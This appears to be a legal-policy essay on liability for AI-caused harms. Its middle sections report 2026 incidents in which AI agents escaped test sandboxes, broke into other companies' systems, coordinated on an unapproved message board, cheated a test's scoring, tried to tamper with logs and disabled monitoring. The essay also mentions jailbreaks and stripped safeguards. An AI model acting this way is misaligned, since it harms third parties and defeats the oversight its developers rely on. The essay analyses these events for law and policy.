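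Another option is an offence of failing to prevent a crime. Under a UK offence in force since September 2025, a large organisation is criminally liable if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it or its clients, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Applying this to AI would be a bigger change than it sounds, because an employer chooses its staff, can supervise them and usually gains from the fraud, while a developer's users are strangers and it gains nothing from an attack beyond a subscription fee.

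China already gives developers some of this responsibility through its 2023 measures on generative AI. According to Fiorinelli and Zucca, the measures treat providers as producers of online content and require them to act against users they discover breaking the law, keep records and report to the authorities. Criminal liability may follow where the conduct amounts to a crime. Fiorinelli and Zucca think criminal law should apply to providers only in cases of actual complicity, and they prefer clear duties to assess and reduce the risk of misuse, comparable to banks' duties on money laundering. Developers can more easily comply with rules that specify what to check than with a threat of punishment for whatever their users do.

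Open-weight developers would have particular trouble complying with a failure-to-prevent offence, because they cannot supervise users or close accounts. If withholding a model were the only reasonable procedure, the offence would amount to a ban on publishing it. A ban may be justified for a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, but banning less dangerous models would seriously hinder the researchers who study and improve them. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and allowed the state to sue them. Critics similarly objected that it would discourage open models, and the governor vetoed it.

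A narrower offence would be easier to justify. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill included an offence of making or supplying AI tools made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images. An equivalent for biological attacks could cover someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards against weapons development and distributes the modified model. It would need an exception for authorised safety testing, because researchers remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. For cyberattacks, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 already covers most of this conduct, and a longer maximum sentence may be more useful than another offence.

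## What if an AI agent breaks in and no person intended it?

Usually nobody has committed a computer crime. An AI agent can carry out all the prohibited conduct without any person having the intention or knowledge that the offence also requires. This happened several times in 2026, when agents that AI companies were testing broke into other organisations' systems. The companies may still have to pay compensation or change how they work, and California has sued OpenAI to force such changes.

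### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were meant to stay inside sandboxes, environments cut off from other computers. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), they got out and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to enter the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company.

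OpenAI was in charge of the test but did not know what its agents were doing. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, says the FBI already knew about the intrusion by the time OpenAI noticed it.

OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Two worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how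 the test's scoring worked. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating and tried to tamper with logs.

OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* still objected to the restrictive terms, and suggested that the law should compel AI companies to accept independent investigators after serious incidents, as happens with air accidents in the United States.

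One agent refused to take part and described another agent's uploads as "malicious". If an employee had written that in an email, prosecutors could have used it to show that someone at the company knew what was happening. In an agent's log, it shows only that the available information was enough to recognise the attack, and does not prove that any person knew.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Their instructions treated their surroundings as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic investigated the incidents itself and concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were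 real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) describes Meta's, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Google's model entered three companies' systems. The problem therefore affects more than one developer, though the causes may differ, since a configuration mistake is a familiar kind of human error, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way out.

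### Why the computer crime offences do not fit

Suppose the July test had taken place in England. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if she causes a computer to perform a function, intending to gain access that is unauthorised and that she knows is unauthorised. The engineer who starts the test causes a computer to perform a function, but she intends the agents to access only the test machines, and she has permission for that. Prosecutors would not need to show that she had a particular computer in mind, but they would still need to show that she intended access she knew was unauthorised.

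The more serious British offences punish people who are reckless about damage, but only if they know that the act causing it is unauthorised. An engineer who suspects that the sandbox might fail and runs the test anyway does not have that knowledge, only a suspicion that a break-in might happen. Comparable Australian and American offences have the same limit.

| Offence | State of mind about the break-in | State of mind about the damage |
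|---|---|---|
| UK, unauthorised access (section 1) | Intends access and knows it is unauthorised | None required |
| UK, impairment and serious damage (sections 3 and 3ZA) | Knows the act is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness |
| Australia, modifying data so as to impair it (section 477.2) | Knows the modification is unauthorised | Recklessness is enough |
| US, reckless damage (Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) | Intentionally gains access without authorisation | Recklessness |

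Knowledge can also come after the break-in starts. If OpenAI's staff had seen the agents inside Hugging Face's servers and let them continue out of curiosity, prosecutors would have had a much stronger case. English courts also treat people as knowing something if they deliberately avoid finding out, but not if they just fail to notice it, even through carelessness.

Charging the company instead of the engineer does not remove the difficulty. English law can attribute a senior person's state of mind to a company, but this does not help prosecutors if no such person knew. Australia's Criminal Code also lets prosecutors rely on corporate culture, and a history of rushed tests and ignored warnings might persuade a court. They would still have to show that an employee, agent or officer carried out the conduct. "Agent" in the Code almost certainly means a person or company acting for the defendant,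 not software, so prosecutors would have to argue that the engineer who started the test substantially contributed to the break-in.

### Offences that do not require knowledge of the break-in

Recklessness is enough for some other offences. In England and Wales, it has been an offence since 2022 to intentionally or recklessly cause or risk serious harm to the public, or a section of it, without a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence is ten years. A break-in at a single software company might not qualify, but a test that shut down a hospital's computers could if prosecutors proved that someone responsible for the test had seen the danger.

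If agents copy personal data, the Data Protection Act 2018 may apply. It is an offence to obtain such data "knowingly or recklessly" without the consent of the organisation that controls it, though the only penalty is a fine.

An employer can breach the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 without intention or recklessness. Employers must protect their staff and the public from risks created by their work, as far as is reasonably practicable. They have to prove that they could not reasonably have done more. The Act would be relevant if a test endangered patients, but not if it only exposed a company's files.

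No prosecutor appears to have charged an AI developer with any of these offences over an agent's break-in. For the offences that require recklessness, the incidents of 2026 will make recklessness easier to prove. In June 2026 a manager might honestly have believed that a sandbox would contain an agent. By December, four large developers had confirmed break-ins during tests, and a manager who then ran a similar test with the same precautions would struggle to claim that they had never thought of the risk.

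### Can the victim recover its losses?

Hugging Face would have a better negligence claim than the victim of an attacker who deliberately misused a model, because no independent criminal came between OpenAI's test and the damage. OpenAI designed the test, chose the safeguards and had the power to stop it. A court would ask whether a reasonable company would have isolated the agents better or noticed the attack sooner. In Anthropic's cases, a claimant could point to the configuration mistake.

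The type of loss could still be a problem, because an English court might treat Hugging Face's costs of investigating the attack and securing its systems as purely financial. In the United States, victims can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act only if someone has violated it, so the question of intention arises again. The Act also expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software. An American victim would therefore probably have to rely on state law.

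India separates compensation from punishment more clearly. Section 43 of the Information Technology Act 2000 makes a person who accesses a computer without permission liable to pay compensation, and its wording does not require intention. Section 66 makes the same conduct a crime only if the person acted dishonestly or fraudulently. A victim of an agent's break-in could rely on section 43 without proving what anyone at the company knew. The company could reply that the agent gained access, not the company, but that argument is weak if the company was running the agent for its own purposes.

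### An ordinary user whose agent exceeds instructions

Unlike a company that tests hacking agents, most people who use agents have not chosen a dangerous activity. Suppose a bookkeeper tells an agent to collect last year's invoices from a supplier's website. Her login has expired, so the agent uses an administrator's password that it finds in an old email. The access is unauthorised, but she neither wanted it nor knew about it, so she has committed no offence under section 1.

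She would also be harder to sue than OpenAI, because she cannot inspect the model or build a sandbox and has no reason to expect that collecting invoices might lead to a break-in. If she approves each step without reading the agent's messages, she may be careless, but that does not amount to knowing about the break-in. If she reads that the agent has used someone else's password and tells it to carry on, she intends the further access and can be guilty from that point.

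Her instructions matter too. Telling an agent to get the invoices "by any means" exposes her to more legal risk than telling it to stop if the login fails. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Czech government suggests that liability might become relevant where someone gives a system a goal without considering the harm it is likely to cause in pursuing it, and could have prevented that harm with proper care.

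If she was careless at work, the supplier would probably sue her employer, because employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence. Her employer might then try to recover the money from the developer, but the contract for the agent may limit or exclude that claim. The developer is usually best placed to prevent the problem, because it can test how the agent behaves when a login fails and correct that behaviour for every user.

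### California's suit against OpenAI

Several US states, including Alabama and Iowa, wrote to OpenAI in August without waiting for anyone to find criminal intent. According to the Iowa Attorney General, they see "an imminent risk of substantial harm" because OpenAI either cannot or will not make its products safe. On 24 August, Alabama issued a subpoena about the company's oversight and safeguards, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

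California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. As Boone describes them, Bonta's claims rely on general law. One is that OpenAI is a public nuisance because its practices endanger the public and critical infrastructure. The other is that OpenAI deceived people with its promises about safety and security. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

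California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested its technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta described the attack as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

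Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. Bonta cites the company's disclosure in October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a later OpenAI research report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These documents help show what the company knew, though the July attack happened before OpenAI published either of them. Citing them as evidence might make other developers more reluctant to publish such findings.

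OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since July the company had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI also said in August that it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. The point about other laboratories may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also makes it harder for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

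California's AI-specific law for frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED. The act requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents, but loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack apparently injured nobody. The state has therefore turned to one of the oldest parts of general law.

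Bonta does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted a break-in for the nuisance claim, but courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeal court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply the state's nuisance law to a manufacturer's opioid marketing. OpenAI can argue that its agents attacked one company and not the public. Bonta can reply that the same practices could lead to an attack on a hospital, and that a court order is meant to prevent that.

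The deception claim avoids that argument because it concerns what OpenAI told people about its safety. But it works only if the company broke its promises. A developer that promised very little would be harder to sue, however dangerous its tests were.

### Remedies discussed at the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe has been studying the wider problem since 2018. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law*, a working group finished a feasibility study in 2020, and a drafting committee then concentrated on automated driving. The Council of Europe's crime committee was later asked to draft a legal instrument on AI and criminal liability, expected by the end of 2025, according to the organisation's questionnaire.

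The questionnaire for governments covered the "negligence dilemma", which arises when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody intended. Latvia replied that the accompanying paper was basically about automated vehicles. Cars are an easier case than computer break-ins because many countries already punish people who carelessly injure others, while few ordinary hacking offences cover carelessness.

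Some governments think that existing negligence law is enough. Germany said that courts can treat AI systems as products, so there is no dilemma. It relied on a decision about a leather spray that made people ill. The court did not need to know exactly how the spray caused the illness, as long as it could rule out other causes. Prosecutors could similarly prove that an AI system caused an injury without explaining every step inside the model.

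That is a good answer to the problem of causation, but it does not create an offence of negligent hacking. Finland noted in its reply that its Criminal Code punishes only intentional acts unless the law provides otherwise, and German law has a similar rule. Germany also acknowledged that it does not punish companies directly, and that it is hard to single out one responsible person when many people worked on a system. Belgium also objected that if a system keeps changing, its maker or user may be unable to foresee what it will do, and negligence requires foreseeability.

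Before the break-ins of 2026, the UK government replied that the core concepts of criminal law in England and Wales can deal with AI, even in cases of the negligence dilemma. That may be right for injuries and deaths, but the Computer Misuse Act would not cover a break-in like the one in July unless someone knew about it. In a separate reply, Scotland suggested that deliberately creating a sufficiently independent agent might in some circumstances amount to "culpable and reckless conduct", a Scottish offence that does not depend on computer misuse law.

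Bosnia and Herzegovina wanted governments to consider strict liability, which means responsibility without proof of fault. Strict criminal liability conflicts with principles that several other governments described. Latvia does not punish people for consequences they could not have foreseen, and Germany's constitution requires personal guilt. Strict liability meets much less objection in civil law. English law already makes keepers of dangerous animals pay for much of the damage the animals cause, even if the keepers were careful.

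A company that tests hacking agents is in a similar position, since it chooses to create the danger and controls how it is contained. Strict civil liability would have given Hugging Face a simpler claim, but it would be much less fair to the bookkeeper and could discourage small research groups from running the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. Limiting it to companies that deliberately test or run agents with strong hacking abilities would avoid the unfairness to the bookkeeper, and insurance might make small research groups less reluctant to run tests.

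The law could also impose a duty to supervise AI systems and keep them secure. Italy saw a need for separate offences for manufacturers that fail to adopt or update security measures. The Czech government thought that liability for developing, training or using AI without due care might become more relevant, but that anyone who had made sufficient efforts to prevent the harm should be exempt. France considered special measures premature and pointed to the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

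This approach suits the break-ins best. A regulator could check whether a company had tested its sandbox, who was watching the agents and how quickly they could stop them. It could act before a break-in and would not have to prove that anyone had foreseen a particular attack. Deciding which precautions are adequate would be hard, since OpenAI had believed that its agents were isolated. Norway and the Czech Republic regard criminal punishment as a last resort, so fines from a regulator might come first. Norway's 2017 law on testing self-driving vehicles has its own provision on criminal liability, which shows that a country can write rules for risky tests without rewriting its whole criminal code.

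One radical proposal is to make the AI system itself a legal person that a court could hold responsible. Belgium's reply explains why this would achieve little in criminal law. Even if a system were a legal person, it is doubtful that it could be guilty in the moral sense that criminal law requires, or that existing punishments would make sense for it. An agent also couldn't pay a fine or compensate a victim unless someone gave it money. A company can be a legal person because it has assets and people who answer for it. Giving an agent the same status could let its developer shift blame to a defendant with no money of its own.

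Governments also disagreed about whether a treaty is needed. Bosnia and Herzegovina supported a new convention on AI and crime. The Czech government preferred, if anything, a narrow protocol to the Budapest Convention, Finland wanted only recommendations, and the UK saw no need for a new instrument. A common offence would be most useful when a test in one country leads to a break-in in another. Extradition and help with evidence usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Few countries treat a merely careless break-in as a crime, so without a common offence this requirement could block both.

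## What does general law leave uncovered?

In Britain and Australia, general law punishes nearly every deliberate attack and makes the larger operators of essential services defend their systems. It does much less about the decisions an AI developer makes before an attack. No official in either country has a clear legal power to make a developer test whether a new model would help an attacker, to see the results, or to delay a dangerous release.

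Two assessments describe the gap more fully. Good Ancestors surveyed 64 experts about Australia in August 2025, and a House of Commons committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements in November 2026.

### The Australian stress test

In the summer of 2025 Australia's governing party was split over AI. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, preferred light regulation, while his predecessor, Ed Husic, wanted a comprehensive law. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended a pause on compulsory guardrails until the government worked out which risks existing regulators could handle. Its final report that December, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), still put this "gap analysis" first.

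Good Ancestors offered its *AI Legislation Stress Test* as an answer, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release. It adapted its method from the UK's national risk assessment, which scores emergencies on common scales so that ministers can compare a flood with a terrorist attack. The experts considered five threats:

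- **Unreliable agent actions:** an AI agent tries to do what its user wants but does it badly, for example by reporting security checks that it never carried out.
- **Unauthorised agent actions:** an agent competently pursues a goal its user did not set, for example by breaking into a database while doing market research.
- **Open-weight misuse:** someone removes the safeguards from a published model and uses it to cause harm.
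- **Access to dangerous capabilities:** a model makes it easier for people to carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Loss of control:** a system escapes its developer's control, for example by copying itself or getting past containment.

Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to a government consultation on cyber security, reports the experts' judgments on each threat. They judged whether the government's measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it happened.

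| Threat | Government measures inadequate | At least moderate harm likely within five years | Significant harm or worse, if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

Each level of harm has a range of deaths and a range of costs, and an event needs to fall within only one of them. Moderate harm means 9 to 40 deaths or a cost of A$20 million to A$200 million. Significant harm means up to 200 deaths or A$2 billion, severe harm means up to 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion, and catastrophic harm means anything above that.

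The experts made access to dangerous capabilities their top policy priority. The 33% in the table is the share who put the chance of at least moderate harm at 55% or more. The median estimate was 40% to 50%, according to *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist by the people who ran the survey. Another figure, 42%, is the share who thought the harm would be catastrophic if it happened, not the share who expected a catastrophe, though the press release's wording could suggest the latter.

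More experts thought open-weight misuse was likely to cause harm, but only 17% thought the harm would be catastrophic. This is reasonable for a danger that already exists. Good Ancestors cites research from July 2025 in which open-weight models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests as published, and with about 95% after the researchers removed their safeguards. The median estimate of the likelihood of loss of control was only 10% to 20%, but 54% of the experts thought the result would be catastrophic.

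### How much weight the survey can bear

Either deaths or financial losses can determine a rating on the survey's scale, which makes the answers on dangerous capabilities hard to interpret. The hack of Jaguar Land Rover, which cost £1.9 billion, would count as severe although nobody died. An expert who expected one expensive AI-assisted hack and no biological attack could therefore have said that at least moderate harm was likely. The survey gives no separate estimate for biological weapons.

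The five threats also overlap, so their likelihoods can't be added together. For example, a criminal who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and uses it to attack a hospital fits two of them. Small differences between percentages mean very little with 64 respondents. If all of them answered both questions, 84% and 86% differ by only one person.

The 64 were not a random sample of experts. They came from universities, law firms and AI laboratories, and those quoted in the press release include the head of AI safety at a non-profit and a researcher on AI governance, so they may have been more worried than most. Good Ancestors also already supported an Australian AI Act before the stress test recommended one. Its *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit* called for an Act when OpenAI launched GPT-5 earlier that month.

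In its article in The Strategist, the charity accepts that existing regulators have most AI risks under control, and names the medicines and aviation regulators as the right bodies for AI in their fields. It objects that nobody is responsible for general-purpose models.

A more serious limit is that the experts gave opinions about "government measures", which include budgets and policing as well as statutes. An expert might call the measures inadequate because no law covers developers, or because the police have too few cyber specialists. A legal test would take a particular attack, list every offence, duty and power that applied, and identify who could have used each one and when. There is no agreed way to do this on a national scale. The Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission to Productivity Commission interim report* points out that authoritative bodies differ on what a gap analysis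 involves. The government's view is not a legal test either. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* says that Australia has strong protections against many risks and continues to assess whether its laws are suitable.

The survey is also old for this subject. Since August 2025 Australia has announced an AI safety institute, one of the measures Good Ancestors wanted, so some experts might now be less critical. Other events give them reason to be more critical. Within a year of the survey, OpenAI's agents got past containment, which the charity counts as loss of control. It is unclear whether the damage reached A$20 million, but a threat that most of the experts thought fairly unlikely to cause even moderate harm now looks less remote.

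The Strategist's comparison with other emergencies deserves the most caution. It ranks loss of control alongside pandemics, and all five threats above a terrorist attack on public transport. The official British scores for terrorism draw on secret intelligence about who wants to attack and what they can do. Good Ancestors' experts had no comparable information, so the two sets of scores are not equally reliable. The survey is good evidence that informed people were worried, but weaker evidence about which laws were missing.

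### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) finds that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. On 13 October 2026, five weeks before publishing it, the committee questioned former employees of AI companies, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, officials, and the director of AISI. One former OpenAI researcher told the MPs that AI companies were taking "catastrophically high" risks (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). *Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps, which fall into four groups.

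| What is missing | The committee's gaps | Nearest general law in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| A standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk; evidence of safety before release; independent checks on developers' claims | Health and safety law, if a model endangers people physically |
| Information for the government | A legal right of access to models; compulsory incident reports; better protection for whistleblowers | Incident reports from operators; general whistleblowing law |
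| Control over what developers do | Controls on training, internal use and containment; a power to restrict or halt deployment; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Court orders against a public nuisance |
| Redress | Adequate liability and remedies | Negligence and product liability |

The first group matters because a regulator cannot enforce a limit that nobody has set. Other dangerous industries have limits. For example, the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates British workplaces, has suggested treating the risk of an accident at a single site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is above about 1 in 5,000 a year. Nobody has set such a figure for an AI model, and it would be hard to apply one. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from the records of thousands of similar valves, but there is no comparable record for biological attacks with AI.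 *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

The case for independent checks is easier to support. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it said it had put safeguards in place to stop the model from helping with biological weapons. According to Australians for AI Safety, AISI found several jailbreaks, or ways of getting round the model's refusals. An outside tester with access to the model therefore found weaknesses that the public would not have learned about from the company's assurances.

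AISI had that access because OpenAI agreed to it. The committee praises the institute's work but points out that it is not a regulator. AISI can find faults in a model but has no legal power to make the company fix them. Voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path while demands for regulation grow. In a Commons exchange reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected that AISI's testing before release had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images.

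The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence for compulsory incident reports. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and British operators' reporting duties would not have applied to a test by an American developer. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter is in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Replying to a separate letter from the business committee, Narayan said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

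British whistleblowing law already protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety. An engineer at a London laboratory who warned that a model could help people make a biological weapon would have a good case. An engineer who revealed that managers had skipped the company's own safety tests might have a weaker case, because skipping a voluntary test breaks no legal duty. If Parliament made testing compulsory, the same disclosure would gain protection without any change to whistleblowing law.

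General law leaves a gap on the irreversible release of open-weight models. Nobody can recall these models once they are published, so every useful decision about them has to come before then. The committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more of them and that they are cheap and easy to adopt.

### What the committee recommends

The committee makes recommendations on each gap, but thinks no single approach is enough. It suggests that five may be necessary: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new legislation would work together, and to make regulation flexible enough to keep up with the technology. It also says that the government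 must have the skills to understand the risks it manages. The committee is now collecting evidence on a convention that Britain could pursue during its presidency of the G20 in 2027.

The proposal on criminal misuse is the least convincing for the attacks considered here, because they are already crimes. A new offence would be useful mainly for the few people existing law does not cover, such as someone who plans a ransomware attack alone with a chatbot. The committee is more convincing on developers, because most of the gaps it identifies concern powers that no British authority has.

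Its evidence is limited because it heard from no prosecutor, police chief or DNA supplier at the October hearing, and they could have said most about how well existing law works. Its recommendations are not binding. By convention the government replies within two months, so a reply would be due by mid-January 2027, but the Business Secretary has already rejected compulsory independent testing before release.

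Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, reached a similar view from different evidence. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on discrimination, privacy and remedies, and calls the law "patchy and confused". The committee objects that developers can use contracts to pass liability to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses often have less money and are less able to find a fault. A hospital that signed such a contract could have to pay for harm caused by a weakness that only the developer could have corrected.

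### Can punishment prevent a catastrophe?

Supporters of new duties on developers argue that punishment comes too late to prevent the worst attacks. Criminal law deters people who fear being caught and have something to lose. The four men who bombed London's transport system in July 2005 died in the attack, so no prison sentence could have deterred them. Some people who would release a disease might also expect to die, or not care whether they do.

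Other attackers expect not to be caught. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI took almost seven years to conclude that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, so a life sentence may have little effect on someone who thinks that nobody will trace them. Hackers are even less likely to be punished if their own governments protect them.

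Criminal law can stop some attackers whom the threat of punishment does not deter, because offences of preparation allow police to arrest people before they attack. In October 2024 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said that MI5 and the police had disrupted 43 late-stage terrorist plots since March 2017. A law that punished only completed attacks would not have allowed arrests at that stage. Criminal law can also deter the people around an attacker who is ready to die. A supplier or a friend with a career and a family may refuse to help, or may call the police.

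AI weakens this reply somewhat. Many plots come to light because the plotter has to ask other people for skills or materials. If a model can answer questions the plotter would once have asked an accomplice, fewer people have a chance to notice the plot. The company that runs the model may notice instead, but no British or Australian law clearly requires it to look for plots.

An attacker who expects to die or to escape abroad may not fear punishment, but may still give up or choose another target if the attack looks unlikely to work. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. Good backups deter ransomware gangs in this way, and DNA suppliers deter would-be biological attackers by checking orders. This kind of deterrence depends on precautions by people other than the attacker. If those people have no duty to take precautions, criminal law cannot fill the gap by increasing the attacker's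 sentence.

### Can compensation prevent one?

Civil liability targets companies, which are easier to deter than terrorists because they have assets to lose. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for deciding whether to control a risk through lawsuits or through rules made in advance. Lawsuits work better if companies know more about the risk than officials do, and if a regulator would be expensive to run. Advance rules work better if a company could not pay for the harm, or would probably never be sued.

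Developers of frontier AI know far more about their models than any government does, which favours liability over regulation. But a catastrophe could bankrupt any developer, and proving that its model had made a difference would be much harder after a biological attack than after the theft of a database, because a patient may not know where an infection came from or whether a chatbot helped to create it.

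British law uses more than lawsuits to control other risks of this size. The operator of a nuclear power station must pay for injuries and damage even if it was careful, up to a legal limit, and must have insurance or other funds to cover the claims. Compensation helps victims but could not put right a major release of radiation, so the operator also needs a licence before it can build or run the reactor, and inspectors can make it stop.

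The comparison with nuclear reactors is imperfect because a model, unlike a reactor, needs someone to misuse it before it can cause a disaster. Chatbots also have far more harmless uses than reactors, so wrongly refusing to license one would deprive the public of more. But a bankrupt developer still couldn't pay for the damage. Liability could give developers and software companies a useful incentive to prevent ordinary cyberattacks, where losses may be in the thousands or millions of pounds, if courts were willing to impose it.

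### Developers outside the country

The Commons committee notes that American and Chinese companies, which are outside the UK's jurisdiction, make most of the strongest models. Even if a British court convicted one of these companies, it would need a way to collect the fine. A victim who wins damages in London faces a similar problem if the developer has no assets in Britain. A treaty on enforcing civil judgments took effect for the UK in July 2025, but neither the United States nor China had joined it by then. American state courts often enforce foreign judgments without the treaty.

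General law is hard to enforce against foreign developers, and AI-specific law would have the same limit. A British statute could order a Chinese developer to test its models, but the developer could ignore it. Either kind of law is much easier to enforce against a company with British staff, offices or customers.

The fact that some AI developers are based abroad is therefore a weak reason to replace general law, but a stronger reason to use the parts of it that apply inside the country. A British hospital must protect its network no matter who made the attacker's model. Similarly, an Australian permit condition on imported DNA would apply to the buyer in Australia, wherever the attacker found instructions.

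### Missing laws and laws that nobody enforces

Some alleged gaps in the law are failures to use existing law. One test is whether the problem would remain if regulators and police had enough staff and money and used every power they already had. If it would, the country needs a new power or duty; otherwise it needs better enforcement.

In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked computers around the world and disrupted at least a third of England's NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The attack was already a crime, and in 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, who has never stood trial. Microsoft had published a fix two months before the attack, but many trusts had not installed it. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found that the health service's digital agency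 had inspected 88 trusts and passed none of them, but the agency had no power to make them improve.

WannaCry exposed old equipment and unpatched software, which were mostly problems of money and management. It also exposed the agency's lack of power, which was a gap in the law. A new computer crime or a tougher sentence would not have helped. The security duties that took effect in 2018 gave regulators some of the missing powers.

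Much of the AI-assisted hacking of autumn 2026 resembles WannaCry in that it mostly exploited ordinary weaknesses. Enforcing existing duties and helping small operators meet them would therefore probably achieve more, and sooner, than a law on frontier models. Many American water systems were already breaking existing rules, and a new AI law would not have made them replace their passwords.

Regulators often cannot do this work. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* finds that many British regulators lack resources, powers and technical knowledge of AI. Of these, only the lack of powers is a gap in the law. A witness at a UK parliamentary hearing criticised the government for having no announced plan to deal with "significant gaps in regulatory capability and resourcing".

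At the same hearing, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, described a gap that money could not fill. He said AI is regulated in the UK "only incidentally and not well", with very few rules on developing, adapting, hosting or selling it (UK Parliament transcript). In the exchange with Dodds, the government answered that many rules apply to AI at the point of use, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers bring unregulated chatbots under requirements on illegal content. Both statements can be true, because rules at the point of use affect the hospital that installs a model and the criminal who attacks it, but not the developer's decision to publish the model.

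### Do materials and access still stop attackers?

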